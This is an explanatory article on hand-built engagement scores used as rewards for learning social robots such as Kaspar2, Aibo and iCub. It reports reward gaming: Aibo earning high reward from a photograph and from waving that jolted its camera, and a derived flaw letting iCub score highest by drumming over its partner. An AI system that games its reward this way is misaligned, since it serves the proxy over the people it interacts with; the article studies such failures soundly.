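# Hand-built engagement scores as rewards for social robots: how they are made, gamed and misread

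## What an engagement score is and how a robot learns from it

Social robots are physical robots that interact and communicate with people. They give directions in shopping malls, tutor children, tell jokes and lead exercises. Some follow rules that an engineer fixed in advance. Others learn by trial and error, and need a number after each action to show how well it went. When the aim is to hold a person's interest, that number can be an engagement score, which a program computes from camera, microphone and other sensor data as a proxy for how engaged the person is.

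Engineers often write the formula for the score by hand, as they did for the peek-a-boo games of the robot Kaspar2, the drumming of the humanoid iCub and the distance that Robovie II keeps from people. The robot then learns to do whatever raises the score. This helps only to the extent that the score tracks the person's engagement, and the two can diverge in several ways.

### Engagement and its outward signs

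Sidner, Lee and colleagues, in *Explorations in Engagement for Humans and Robots*, defined engagement as the process by which people start, keep up and end their perceived connection in an interaction. They were working on Mel, a robot penguin that demonstrated an invention to visitors. *Engagement in Human-Agent Interaction* (Oertel, Castellano and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 169 papers and found that this was the most common definition among those that treat engagement as a process. Other researchers treat it as a state, so that a person is either engaged or not at any given moment. Researchers also distinguish social engagement, which is with the robot, from task engagement, which is with the puzzle or game that the person and robot share.

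A score doesn't fit well with the definition of engagement as a process. It gives one number per moment, as if engagement were a state. It also tends to reward only connection, whereas the definition includes ending the connection. A friendly goodbye is engagement handled well, but a score that rewards attention falls to zero as the visitor walks off.

The larger difficulty is that nobody can observe a perceived connection from outside. *Are You Still With Me?*, a paper on estimating engagement from a robot's point of view, points out that engagement is an internal mental state. Robots and human observers therefore have to rely on external cues, usually the direction of the eyes, face and torso, the distance to the robot, speech, nods, and actions on a shared object such as a drum.

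These cues track engagement less closely than they seem to. Sidner and colleagues filmed a man hosting a woman visitor for about five minutes and checked how often she followed his gaze, by looking back when he looked at her and looking where he looked when he turned elsewhere. They had assumed that a listener would do this almost all the time. He changed where he was looking 82 times that they could count, and she followed 45 of those changes, or 55%. Of the 37 she missed, 11 were glances of under a second. In 14 cases she nodded instead, often adding an "mm-hm", and in most of the remaining 12 she had something else to do. She doesn't seem to have been losing interest, but a score that gave one point per followed look would have given her only 45 out of 82. The study covered only one pair of people, and Sidner and colleagues did not generalize from it to everyone.

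The designers used the film to write rules for Mel. Mel's program does not treat a visitor's wandering gaze as a wish to leave. It counts a nod as a sign of understanding only around the moments when Mel is waiting for a response. If visitors stay silent when it is their turn to speak, Mel asks whether they want to stop. Nobody in the film ever failed to take a turn, so the designers came up with the rule about silence themselves. Hand-built scores also combine observation with guesswork.

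### Reward, policy and trial and error

Mel's rules stayed fixed, but other robots learn from experience through reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (Akalin and Loutfi, 2021) describes this as finding good behaviour through trial-and-error interaction with an environment. The reward is the number the robot tries to maximise through its actions. The policy is its rule for choosing those actions, and the robot learns by changing its policy based on past rewards.

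Take an imaginary robot with two actions, waving and drumming. Its engineers pay it 1 point if the person looks at it and 3 points if the person drums back. The robot keeps one estimate per action of what that action earns, and both start at zero. After each try it moves the estimate for the action it took halfway towards the reward it got:

new estimate = old estimate + ½ × (reward − old estimate)

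Most of the time it picks the action with the higher estimate. Now and then it picks at random, because otherwise it would never find out about an action that it had not tried. Five tries might go like this:

| Try | Action | Reward | Estimate for waving | Estimate for drumming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wave | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | drum (picked at random) | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | drum | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
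| 4 | drum | 0 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 5 | wave | 1 | 0.75 | 0.375 |

The person happened to glance away twice, at tries 3 and 4, and the robot went back to waving. Five tries are far too few to show which action is better, but a person would lose patience long before the robot had made thousands.

A learner of this kind is called a bandit, after the slot machine, because each action is like an arm to pull. In a bandit problem, the robot's action does not affect which situation comes next. Q-learning, which Akalin and Loutfi found to be the most common method in social robotics, keeps a separate estimate for each action in each situation. It also adds to the reward a discounted share of the best estimate for the next situation, so an action can get credit for leading to a later success.

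A learning algorithm works the same way whatever its reward is meant to measure. In *What you reward is what you learn*, Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026) showed how much the choice of reward matters. They put a 28 cm humanoid robot in a Japanese shopping mall for 12 days to give directions. At the start of each of more than 1,400 encounters, a bandit algorithm chose one of six speaking styles, which combined a slow, normal or fast pace with concise or detailed speech. Only the definition of success differed between conditions. In one condition an encounter succeeded if the visitor rated it 6 or 7 out of 7, in another if the conversation reached a thank-you or a goodbye, and in another if it lasted at least two turns, which Song and colleagues treat as a proxy for engagement.

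When success meant two turns, fast, detailed speech had the highest success rate of the six styles (70 of 117 encounters). When success meant a proper goodbye, it failed in all eight encounters, and the robot almost stopped using it. Normal, concise speech had the highest success rate for both goodbyes (58 of 148) and ratings. Song and colleagues suggest that detailed answers prolong a conversation and so prevent a clean ending. That can't fully explain the result, since detailed answers at normal speed reached a goodbye 36% of the time. The conditions also had different visitors. Sensor error, however, cannot explain the gap between goodbyes and turns, because three of the researchers watched by video link and voted on each outcome in both conditions.

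### How engineers build a score by hand

People judged the mall robot's conversations, but a robot that must score itself needs a formula based on sensor data. The waving and drumming robot is a useful example of how engineers arrive at one. All the numbers here are invented.

Engineers begin by watching people. Suppose that pairs of people who enjoy drumming together mostly face each other and take turns. The engineers pick signs of this that a sensor can detect: a face turned towards the robot, and the sound of a drum hit. They then turn each sign into a variable. The face variable is 1 if the detector finds a face and 0 if it does not, and the drum variable is the number of hits.

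Engagement in a turn-taking game is hard to judge from a single instant, so the engineers choose a sliding window, the most recent few seconds of data, and the program recounts everything in it at every timestep. In this example, the window is five seconds long and there are two timesteps per second, so it always holds ten timesteps. A one-second window would make a person who pauses to listen to the robot look like one who has quit, while a one-minute window would let the robot collect points for drum hits that happened long before its latest action and had nothing to do with it.

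Weights and limits come next. Say that facing the robot for the whole window is worth 2 points, and each drum hit by the person is worth 1, up to a limit of 4, so that someone hammering away cannot swamp everything else. Because the game is about taking turns, the engineers add an overlap penalty, which subtracts for moments when both partners act at once: here, 1 point for each timestep in which both drum. If the person faces the robot in 8 of the 10 timesteps and hits the drum 5 times, twice on top of the robot's own drumming, the score is

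2 × 0.8 + 4 − 2 = 3.6

The robot still earns 2 points when a person sits still and stares at it without touching the drum, even if the robot is drumming alone. To prevent this, the engineers can add a history constraint, a rule that the robot earns reward for an action only if the person did something relevant within the window. The robot then earns nothing for drumming at someone who has not drummed in the past five seconds. It still earns 2 points for waving at them, because the constraint applies only to drumming.

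The procedure does not determine the weights, and in practice they can differ greatly in size. Akalin and Loutfi reproduce the formula that Keizer and colleagues used for a robot serving several customers. The robot gains 350 points for a completed order, loses 2 if a customer is ready to order and it has not attended to them, loses 1 while service is under way, and incurs further penalties for rudeness, such as turning away from someone who is still talking. The reward for a completed order is therefore 175 times the penalty for a waiting customer.

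The alternative to a hand-built score is one learned from human ratings. People label recordings by how engaged the person in them looks, and a program fits a model to reproduce those labels.

### Proxies, gaming, misreading and sensor failure

A step counter shows three ways such a number can fail. Suppose its owner wants to exercise more and tracks the daily step total. The total is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the thing that matters. Shaking the counter while sitting on the sofa is gaming, because it raises the proxy without any exercise. If the owner pushes a pram for an hour with both hands on the handle, a counter on the wrist may record almost nothing. This is a misreading, because the number is wrong even though nobody tried to exploit it. If the battery dies at breakfast, the total for the day is zero, just as it would be after a day in bed. This is sensor failure,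 and it does most harm when the formula treats missing data as a real zero.

Robots have versions of each. *User Experience Estimation in Human-Robot Interaction Via Multi-Instance Learning* (2025)

 gives an example of misreading that applies to any score built on gaze. The person in that paper's example holds eye contact with a robot and so counts as highly engaged, while feeling uncomfortable or frustrated. The error can also run the other way. In the experiment behind *Leveraging Systems and Control Theory for Social Robotics* (2025), people solved puzzles on a screen with a robot beside them, and an engagement-measuring tool watched them through a camera above the screen. The tool allowed for only one point of focus. It gave high scores to people who looked at the screen and low scores to people who looked away, including those who looked away in order to look at the robot.

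Sensors often fail because something blocks their view, sometimes the robot's own hands. This is called occlusion. A face detector that loses a face returns the same zero whether the person has left, turned round or hidden behind their hands as part of a game.

A robot can game its score only if it learns. Suppose the drumming robot, before it has a history constraint, finds that a sudden loud roll makes people turn and stare. The facing term rewards this with up to 2 points, so the estimate for drumming rises and the robot drums more. It has learned to startle people without intending to cheat, because it only updates a table of estimates, and "gaming" describes what happens to those numbers. Most of the robots in this literature are simple learners of roughly this kind, trained in short trials because, as Akalin and Loutfi note, long sessions tire people and wear down the hardware.

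Even a genuine rise in visible attention may not be worth having. *When Should Robots Intervene?* (Hriscu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) computed an engagement score from head direction, torso direction and distance, and used it to time a robot's interventions while 32 volunteers played nurses collecting items for a patient. One version of the robot followed people around and prompted them whenever they turned away, even asking them to look at it while they talked. The other waited until someone spoke to it, turned towards it or seemed likely to benefit from help. On a questionnaire, the volunteers reported nearly equal engagement with the insistent robot (3.64) and the restrained one (3.57), but rated the insistent robot as clearly more intrusive, at 2.88 against 1.91 on a five-point scale. Preferences split 14 to 15, and some people welcomed the company, so the study doesn't show that robots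 should be less attentive. Neither version learned from the score, but a robot trained to earn reward from faces turned towards it would have no penalty for being a nuisance.

### How common engagement rewards are

Akalin and Loutfi list 24 entries in their table of social robots that learn from human feedback, and five of them include engagement in the reward. The share is larger if related signals such as smiles, laughter and signs of discomfort are counted. Many of the others learn from a person who presses a button or touches the robot to signal "good" or "bad", which avoids having to guess the person's reaction but requires them to give feedback deliberately.

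Few of the five are entirely hand-built. Two of them, both tutoring robots for children, use a weighted sum in which the engagement value comes from Affectiva, a commercial program that analyzes facial expressions. The designers chose what to add to that value, which was the child's facial mood in one case and points for learning, from −100 to +100, in the other.

Research on measuring engagement has moved towards learned models. Sorrentino, Fiorini and Cavallo, in *From the Definition to the Automatic Assessment of Engagement in Human–Robot Interaction*, reviewed 28 papers and found that most treat the problem as classification, sorting people into two or more levels of engagement from their behaviour and the context. Ravandi, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Approaches for User Engagement Detection in Human-Robot Interaction*, surveyed detectors that use neural networks. These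 detectors need labelled examples, which may come from trained annotators or from the people being observed, so they still depend on human judgement. The survey reports that distance and gaze remain useful signs of engagement, as they were for the hand-written formulas.

Recent surveys of robot learning cover engagement rewards less. *A survey on deep reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction* (August 2026) divides the field into physical contact, learning from demonstrations and feedback, shared control, and certified safety, with no heading for engagement rewards. Work on these rewards still continues, in the mall trial and in therapy. In *Learning-based personalisation of robot behaviour for robot-assisted therapy*, Stolarz, Mitrevski and colleagues (2024) compared several rewards that combined a person's engagement with their performance in an activity. They found that the choice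 of formula had an important effect on which actions the robot could choose.

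## Kaspar2: a face and a voice as the reward for peek-a-boo

Kaspar2 is an upper-body humanoid robot from the University of Hertfordshire, with cameras in its eyes, a mouth that can smile or frown, and arms that can cover its face with its hands. *Developing Social Action Capabilities in a Humanoid Robot* (Mirza, Nehaniv and colleagues, 2008) describes an attempt to have it learn peek-a-boo from scratch in a few minutes. An adult playing with a baby usually does both the hiding and the calling of "peekaboo!", but here the robot hid its face and the person called out when it reappeared.

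The reward was a very simple engagement score that combined the presence of a face in the camera image with the loudness of the sound at the microphone. Its only memory was a count of how long the face had been in view. The rest of the memory was in the learning method, although a later version for the iCub robot moved some of it into the score.

### Choosing an action by its likeness to the past

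The method is called the interaction history architecture. Kaspar2 stores stretches of its own sensor data and looks for earlier moments that resemble the present one, whereas the waving and drumming robot kept a table of estimates.

Kaspar2 read its sensors about every 300 milliseconds, and each set of readings was one timestep. At every second timestep it stored an "experience", which consisted of the last 16 timesteps of data (20 in some runs) from its motors, camera and microphone, or about five to six seconds. With each experience it also stored the action it took next and a quality value, which was the highest reward it received in the following 32 or 40 timesteps, or roughly 10 to 12 seconds.

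The robot needs this look-ahead because its hands cover its cameras while it hides, so the face detector loses the partner's face and provides no reward until the hands go down. If the robot judged each moment only by the reward at that moment, hiding would score poorly.

To find similar experiences, the robot needs a distance between them. It uses the information distance, which measures how much uncertainty about each of two streams of data remains once the other is known:

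d(X, Y) = H(X | Y) + H(Y | X)

H(X | Y) is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about X when Y is known. Suppose one sensor reads 1, 0, 1, 0 in one experience and 1, 1, 0, 0 in another. Knowing a value in one stream doesn't help you guess the matching value in the other, so one bit of uncertainty remains in each direction and the distance is 2. If the second stream were 0, 1, 0, 1, each value would determine the other and the distance would be zero, even though the two streams never agree. The distance between two whole experiences is the sum of these distances over all the sensors.

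Mirza, Nehaniv and colleagues point out in *Grounded Sensorimotor Interaction Histories in an Information Theoretic Metric Space* that a distance of zero therefore does not mean that two experiences are the same. They had a robot dog watch a moving ball and predict its path from the most similar past experience. It often needed only one earlier example. But it sometimes matched a ball on one side of a circle with a ball on the other side, and predicted the half-circle that the ball had just finished.

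When it is time to act, Kaspar2 takes up to four of the nearest stored experiences and gives each a weight:

weight = mass × quality ÷ distance²

The mass is the number of similar experiences that the program has merged into this one. The robot then draws an experience at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and repeats the action that followed it. Suppose one past experience led to waving, with a quality of 0.75 and a distance of half a bit, and another led to hiding, with a quality of 1 and a distance of one bit. If each has a mass of 1, the weights are 3 and 1, so the robot is three times as likely to wave. If the distances were equal, it would be more likely to hide, by four to three.

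The draw also includes a chance of a random action. A setting called the temperature controls this chance, which falls as the run goes on. Without random actions the robot would never start acting, because its history is empty at first.

Closeness counts for so much in the weights that a reward of 1 has only a small advantage over a reward of 0.75, but forgetting makes the advantage much larger. The program deletes any experience with a quality of 0.9 or less once it is older than the 32 or 40 timesteps used to judge it. A robot that has earned 0.75 for something can therefore repeat it for only a few seconds before the memory is deleted.

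### The reward and its two safeguards

The reward is

reward = min(1, 0.75 × (face score + sound score))

Mirza and colleagues print "max" where this formula has "min". With "max", the reward could never fall below 1, even in an empty room. They explain that neither signal can reach the maximum without support from the other, which requires "min".

*Grounded Sensorimotor Interaction Histories for Ontogenetic Development in Robots* (Mirza, 2008), the lead author's doctoral thesis, gives the details of the two scores. The face score rises by 0.25 at each timestep in which the detector finds a face, so it reaches 1 after 1.2 seconds. It stays there for two timesteps, then loses a twentieth of its value at each timestep after that, which is called habituation. If the detector loses the face, the score drops to zero at once and the count starts again.

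The sound score depends only on loudness, so any noise as loud as "peekaboo!" gets the same score. The score is 1 above a threshold and the square of the loudness below it, which reduces the effect of background noise.

Some values that follow from the formula:

| What the sensors pick up | Face score | Sound score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face in view for 4 timesteps, silence | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
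| Loud call, no face | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Face in view for 4 timesteps, loud call | 1 | 1 | 1 (1.5 before the cap) |
| Face in view for 1 timestep, loud call | 0.25 | 1 | 0.94 |
| Face in view for 26 timesteps, silence | 0.36 | 0 | 0.27 |

One safeguard is the factor of 0.75, which limits the reward for a silent face or a voice without a face to at most 0.75, below the 0.9 that an experience needs to be kept. The counts in the thesis suggest that this worked. The program deleted between 82% and 91% of the robot's experiences in the three runs without encouragement, compared with between 25% and 60% in the eight runs where the robot learned to hide.

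The other safeguard is habituation, which stops the robot from continuing to collect a high reward by staring at a face. After about eight seconds of unbroken view, the face adds little to the reward. This safeguard is weak because any break in the view resets it. The robot can get a fresh face score by hiding behind its hands, which suits peek-a-boo, but also by turning its head away and back. The same reset happens if the detector accidentally loses the face for one timestep.

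Even the combination of a face and a sound is easy to achieve. A sound score of one third earns the maximum reward if the face score is at its full value, and a single timestep with a detected face is enough to save the experience from deletion when the sound is loud.

### What happened in the 22 runs

The robot and its partner faced each other a few feet apart for about two to three minutes per run. The robot had 17 actions, nine of which were movements such as waving an arm, turning the head or hiding the face. It also smiled or frowned to show the partner its current reward.

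In 16 runs the partner encouraged hiding. In three, the partner instead encouraged the robot to turn its head to the left or to make a "thinking" pose with a hand at the chin. In the last three, the partner gave little or no encouragement, and a run counted as a success if the robot did not settle on any particular movement.

| Condition | Runs | Success | Failure | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
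| Hiding encouraged | 16 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Other action encouraged | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Little or no encouragement | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Mirza and colleagues report success in 14 of the 20 runs whose outcome they could decide, or 70%. That figure combines three different tasks. For peek-a-boo alone, the count from their table is 8 out of 14, or 57%.

The eight successful runs do look like learning. In these runs, deliberate hiding (hiding that the robot chose from its history rather than at random) made up 17% to 62% of all movements, compared with 0%, 0% and 2.5% in the three runs without encouragement. In one of those three, nobody was there, and the robot gradually stopped moving and mostly rested.

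Several of the failures came from bad luck at the start. In one, the robot never hid its face, so the partner had nothing to encourage, and the robot settled into resting and the thinking pose. In another, it hid only twice and spent most of its time turning its head. In the best run, hiding was the first thing it tried. With so few minutes of play and so many possible actions, early random choices can determine the result.

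The judging was also somewhat loose. As a rough guide, a run could pass if the robot deliberately chose the encouraged action more than about 10–15% of the time, but the researchers also looked through each record for repeated behaviour. One hiding run failed at 14% because the robot chose to wave more often (18%). A run that encouraged turning the head left passed at 12%, even though the robot chose to wave its left arm 39% of the time, according to the action counts in Mirza's thesis. By the standard of the failed run, this one should have failed too, which would make the total 13 out of 20.

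A bigger limitation is that the partner in every run was the lead author, who knew how the robot and the software worked. The paper acknowledges this and recommends trying people without such knowledge. The lead author was presumably about as engaged when encouraging hiding as when encouraging a head turn, and the conditions differed in when the calls came. The sound half of the reward therefore worked much like the button that other robots' trainers press for "good". The experiment is decent evidence that a robot can learn what a trainer praises by voice, but not much evidence that a face and a loud noise show how engaged an ordinary person is.

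### Late praise

Even an expert trainer could teach the robot the wrong behaviour. In run d0050, the robot hid its face, returned to its resting position facing front, and turned its head to the side before the trainer encouraged it. Afterwards it tended to repeat the whole sequence, although the timing varied and it did not always turn its head.

The cause is the same look-ahead that makes peek-a-boo learnable. An experience takes its quality from the best reward in the next 10 seconds or so, so every experience in the stretch before a reward gets the same credit, whatever the partner meant to praise. Hiding needs this credit because its reward comes late, but the head turn got it too because it happened in the same stretch.

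Mirza and colleagues counted the run as a success because the robot deliberately chose hiding for 26% of its movements. They present the repeated sequence as a strength, since it shows that the method can reproduce more than single actions. That is fair, but the robot could not tell which parts of the sequence mattered. The score was correct about the face and the voice in this run, but because of when it came, the robot also learned something extra.

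### A picture for a partner

Before Kaspar2, the same group had tried the game on Aibo, Sony's robot dog, with a reward that used the face detector alone. Two linked quantities produced it. "Desire" grew while a face was missing, as long as the robot had been earning reward recently, and "motivation", which served as the reward, rose when the face came back. For each timestep with a face in view, the rule was

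change in motivation = 0.12 × desire + 0.02 × (0.25 − motivation)

Desire falls while the face stays in view, so motivation settles at 0.25 under a constant gaze. Motivation gets close to 1 only if the robot loses the face and finds it again several times. This builds the rhythm of peek-a-boo into the reward much more directly than Kaspar2's formula does.

Mirza and colleagues report that Aibo produced peek-a-boo in 10 of 15 trials with a person who sat passively in front of it. In four it got stuck, usually repeating something like a wave. For the next experiment, the researchers replaced the person with a picture of a face, 40 cm from the robot. *Peekaboo* gives sensible reasons for this: the researchers wanted to compare different lengths of stored experience, and a picture behaves the same way in every trial. In 18 of the 36 two-minute trials, the robot produced peek-a-boo by hiding.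 These included all six trials in which it acted purely at random, though only robots that used their history kept up long, regular sequences. The best hiding sequence lasted 76 seconds.

So a robot could earn a high reward for a social game without a partner. The detector found something that met its criteria for a face, and the reward used no other information about the partner.

The robot also gamed the reward by waving instead of hiding. In some trials, its paw came down on its hind leg at the end of a wave and jolted its body, so the camera lost the face for a moment. Any gap longer than 50 milliseconds counted as a disappearance, so the reward stayed high as the robot went on waving. The longest sequence in the experiment, 840 timesteps or about 100 seconds, was of this kind. Mirza and colleagues call the waving an emergent behaviour and describe the reward system as overly sensitive.

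Kaspar2's formula would have blocked the silent version of this. A picture without sound gives a reward of at most 0.75, and the robot soon forgets whatever earned it. But a picture next to a loud radio would give a reward of 1 for about eight seconds at a time, and the robot could renew it by looking away and back.

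## The iCub drumming score: counts, an overlap penalty and a history constraint

Kaspar2's reward depended only on a face and a noise, not on anything the robot did. The robot got no more reward when a partner called out at the right moment in a game than when a partner shouted at it to stop. *Interaction Histories and Short-Term Memory* (Broz, Nehaniv and colleagues, 2019) describes a reward that compares what the robot and its partner did over the past few seconds. The same four researchers had already published the formulas and results in a 2012 preprint, *Interaction Histories and Short Term Memory*.

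Their robot was the iCub, a toddler-sized humanoid from the European research project RobotCub. It has a camera in each eye, and lights under its face cover form a mouth and eyebrows. It learned peek-a-boo and drumming by the same method as Kaspar2, recalling similar experiences and repeating actions that had earned reward.

The drumming score combines counts of each partner's drumming with an overlap penalty and a history constraint. A robot could still earn most of the score by never letting its partner have a turn, as a little algebra shows.

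### The set-up and the total reward

The person sat about a metre from the iCub, across a small table that held an electronic drum for the person and a toy drum for the robot. The person wore a gaze tracker, a headset that films the scene in front of the wearer and records where in it they are looking. Ten times a second, the system checked whether the person's gaze fell on the robot's face, whether the robot's eye camera could find the person's face, and whether the electronic drum had picked up a beat. Broz and colleagues did not use the microphone in this experiment, so calling "peekaboo!" added nothing to the score by itself.

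The robot had eleven actions. It could raise, lower or wave either arm, return to its home position, hide its face, get ready to drum, hit the drum, or briefly do nothing. Each action was a fixed sequence of movements, and the robot had to learn how to put the actions in order. To take a turn drumming, for example, it had to get ready, hit the drum any number of times, and then lower its right arm or return to the home position.

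The total reward was a plain sum:

reward = attention + peek-a-boo score + drumming score

The attention score was 1 in any timestep when the person looked at the robot's face and 0 otherwise. The other two scores came from a sliding window that Broz and colleagues call short-term memory, which covered four seconds in the main version of the system. They chose four seconds because it would usually include at least one change of turn in either game. The peek-a-boo score was based on how long each partner hid.

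*Learning behavior for a social interaction game with a childlike humanoid robot*, an early account of the system by Broz, Kose-Bagci and colleagues, also lists the person's presence as a source of reward, but the later papers leave this out. The iCub would earn no attention reward from a photograph placed in front of it, because the system measures attention with a gaze tracker that the person wears.

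Attention is the largest part of the sum when the robot is drumming, because the drumming score never exceeds 0.5 and a look at the robot's face counts for at least twice that. Attention also rewards whatever the robot is doing at the time. Broz and colleagues point out that a partner can teach the robot to wave just by looking at it when it waves. A person who watches the robot's drumming hand or their own drum gets 0 for attention, though those are natural places to look in a drumming game.

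The two game scores served as rewards and were also part of the robot's memory. Each stored experience consisted of 107 variables, including the two scores. Most of the others were joint positions and the brightness of 64 patches of the camera image. Two moments with the same posture and view could therefore differ in the robot's memory if only one came in the middle of a good exchange.

### What people did when they drummed with Kaspar

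The research group had already studied drumming with Kaspar, a child-sized humanoid from the same laboratory as Kaspar2. Those experiments are the best evidence on what a drumming score should measure, although Kaspar did not learn in them and they used no engagement reward.

In *Drum-mate*, by Kose-Bagci, Dautenhahn and colleagues, 12 adults played three games of three minutes each with the robot Kaspar. The person drummed a rhythm, and after a few seconds of silence Kaspar tried to copy it. It couldn't copy very well. It needed at least 0.3 seconds between beats, and it only registered loud ones, because its program had to filter out the noise of its own joints.

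The error was the average difference per turn between the number of beats the person played and the number Kaspar played. It fell from 4.1 in the first game to 2.3 in the third. Kaspar's drumming program didn't change, so the improvement must have come from the people. At first many of them tried long, fast patterns to see what the robot could do. By the third game they had cut their turns from an average of 7.5 beats to 4.6, which Kaspar could handle better.

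People adapt to a robot's pauses as well. In RobotCub's *Results from Interaction Studies on Synchronization, Mirroring and Interaction Kinesics* (2007), 18 schoolchildren drummed with a Kaspar robot that a researcher secretly controlled from a laptop. When Kaspar waited two seconds before replying, the children also left longer pauses before their next phrase. When it nodded and blinked too, the delay also led them to drum for longer.

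This makes it harder to treat a turn-taking score as evidence that the robot has learned. A person who works out how to play with the robot can reduce overlaps and raise the score even if the robot has learned nothing. Partly to avoid this, Broz and colleagues used a single experienced partner for all their iCub trials.

The Kaspar games also showed that good drumming and an enjoyable game are different things. In one of the three games in *Drum-mate*, Kaspar moved its head and blinked as it drummed. This game had the highest average error, 3.5 beats compared with 2.6 in the game without gestures, although with so few people the difference could be due to chance. Six of the 12 people liked it best and none liked it least, while six liked the game without gestures least.

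In the next experiment, reported by Kose-Bagci, Dautenhahn and Nehaniv in *Emergent Dynamics of Turn-Taking Interaction in Drumming Games with a Humanoid Robot*, people cared more about overlap than accuracy. Kaspar now started and stopped according to one of three rules, based on the length of its own last turn and the number of beats in the person's last turn, instead of waiting for silence. One rule gave people turns of only a quarter of a second on average, so Kaspar mostly played on its own. Eight of the 12 participants liked this game least, none liked it best, and some called the interruptions "rude".

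Kaspar could not have learned from an overlap penalty, because it discarded everything people played during its own turns. In the game with the very short turns, people hit the drum about 117 times on average and Kaspar registered 26 of those beats. The iCub program registers beats from the person's electronic drum even while the robot is drumming.

RobotCub's *Studies on human-humanoid interaction kinesics* (2008) reports that the group later repeated both adult experiments with more people, 48 in all, and got the same overall results. It also describes the first drumming tests on the iCub, at a summer school in Italy, where the robot copied people's rhythms and made a sad face if it heard nothing during their turn.

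In *As Time Goes by*, Kose-Bagci, Broz and colleagues connect the Kaspar experiments with the learning iCub and conclude that people seem to prefer a game in which both partners drum for a similar total time. They also report informal observations of the iCub. It drummed much more slowly than a typical person, and its games seemed to go best when it learned to play only a few beats per turn. People seemed to match the length of the robot's turn in seconds rather than its number of beats, so they played more beats than it did.

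A score that measures how good a drumming game is should therefore depend on overlap and on how fairly the partners share the time. The iCub's formula has a term for overlap but not for fairness.

### The formula

Three counts over the sliding window go into the drumming score:

- R is the number of timesteps in which the robot's current action is hitting the drum.
- H is the number of timesteps in which the electronic drum detects a beat by the person.
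- B is the number of timesteps in which both of these are true.

N is the total number of timesteps in the window. With four seconds of data and ten readings a second, N is 40. The score is

drumming score = (½ × (R + H) − B) ÷ N

B is the overlap penalty. Two further rules apply:

- If the robot is hiding its face, the formula does not apply. The score is −0.5 in any timestep when the person hits the drum, and 0 otherwise.
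- If the robot is not hiding but H is zero, the score is 0. This is the history constraint.

Broz and colleagues say they penalize hiding from someone who is drumming because it looks inattentive. The penalty is as large as the maximum score for drumming, but it applies only in timesteps when the person plays a beat. If the person plays four beats while the robot hides for two seconds, the score is −0.5 in four timesteps and 0 in the other 16.

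They added the history constraint so that the robot would not be able "to increase its score simply by drumming at any time". The paper's 2012 preprint says the rule limits the score to turn-taking interactions, while the 2019 article makes the weaker claim that it limits the score to situations in which the person is also drumming. The later wording is more accurate, because a single beat in four seconds satisfies the rule and is hardly turn-taking.

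### What the formula rewards

Everything in this part is a derivation from the published formula. Broz and colleagues did not report that the iCub behaved in these ways.

Take one timestep at a time. If only the robot is drumming, that timestep adds 1 to R and nothing to the other counts, so it contributes ½. If only the person hits the drum, it adds 1 to H and again contributes ½. If both drum, it adds 1 to each of the three counts, which comes to ½ + ½ − 1 = 0. If neither drums, it also contributes 0. So the formula is the same as

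drumming score = ½ × (timesteps in which exactly one partner drums) ÷ N

The overlap penalty therefore only cancels what the two partners would have earned in that timestep, and playing over someone scores the same as silence. The formula can't give a negative number however badly the partners clash, and the only negative value comes from the rule about hiding. This conflicts with the description by Broz and colleagues, who say that drumming engagement, unlike peek-a-boo engagement, can be negative, and that the score can detect and penalise poor synchronisation.

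Apart from the history constraint, R and H are interchangeable in the rewritten formula. Twenty timesteps of robot drumming and four of human drumming therefore earn the same score as the reverse, so the score doesn't measure how evenly the robot and the human shared the drumming.

In practice R and H are far from interchangeable, because the program measures them differently. It counts every timestep of the robot's drum-hitting action, including the time its arm is moving, but only the timesteps with a detected beat for the person. If one iCub stroke took a second (an invented figure), it would fill ten timesteps, while a person's stroke fills one. The robot would then receive ten times as much reward for its own beat as for its partner's.

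Suppose the robot drums for two seconds and then stops, and the person answers with four beats over the next two seconds. The turns are equally long, which fits the informal observation that people match the robot's time. R is 20, H is 4 and B is 0, so the score is 24 × ½ ÷ 40 = 0.30. Now suppose the person plays the same four beats but the robot never stops. The four timesteps in which both drum no longer count, but the 16 between the person's beats now do, so the score rises to 36 × ½ ÷ 40 = 0.45.

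| What happens in the four-second window | Only the robot drums | Only the person drums | Both drum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot drums for 2 s, person answers with 4 beats | 20 | 4 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Robot drums for 2 s, all 4 beats fall in that time | 16 | 0 | 4 | 0.20 |
| Robot drums throughout, person plays 4 beats | 36 | 0 | 4 | 0.45 |
| Robot drums throughout, person plays 1 beat | 39 | 0 | 1 | 0.4875 |
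| Robot drums throughout, person plays nothing | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Robot listens, person plays 4 beats | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.05 |

The overlap penalty works when the robot drums for a fixed time. Clashing with all four beats lowers its score by a third, from 0.30 to 0.20. The penalty fails when the robot can drum for longer. Once the robot is drumming all the time, each beat by the person lowers the score by 0.0125, so the robot scores highest with a partner who taps the drum once every four seconds.

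Without the history constraint, a robot drumming at a silent person would earn 0.5, the highest possible score. The constraint reduces this to zero, as intended, but one tap restores the score to 97.5% of the maximum.

The robot scores higher by stopping to listen only if the person's beats fill more than half of the timesteps it leaves free. Suppose the person plays two beats in the next second, which has ten timesteps. If the robot keeps drumming, it drums alone in eight of them, which adds 8 × ½ = 4 to the sum before the division by N. If it stops, only the person's two beats count, and they add 2 × ½ = 1. The person would have to play more than five beats in that second to make stopping better. A person can drum that fast in a burst, but in the experiment with Kaspar's three timing rules, people averaged only about 0.7 detected beats per second of their own turns.

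That experiment also lets us compare the formula with what people liked. The table below applies the iCub formula to the average figures for each of the three games, assuming that Kaspar drums throughout its turns. The scores are rough estimates and do not come from the study.

| Kaspar's playing time | People's playing time | Liked it best | Liked it least | Estimated iCub score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
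| 151 s | 37 s | 0 | 8 | 0.38 |
| 70 s | 70 s | 6 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 67 s | 99 s | 6 | 3 | 0.21 |

The game that people liked least gets the highest score by a wide margin, mostly because the formula measures the robot's drumming by its duration. Kaspar hit the drum about as often in the evenly shared game (158 times) as in the one it dominated (153 times), so a formula that counted beats for both partners would probably rank the games differently. Kaspar's turns may also have included time for moving its arm into position, which the iCub's formula would leave out. With only 12 people, the comparison is suggestive at best, but it agrees with the algebra.

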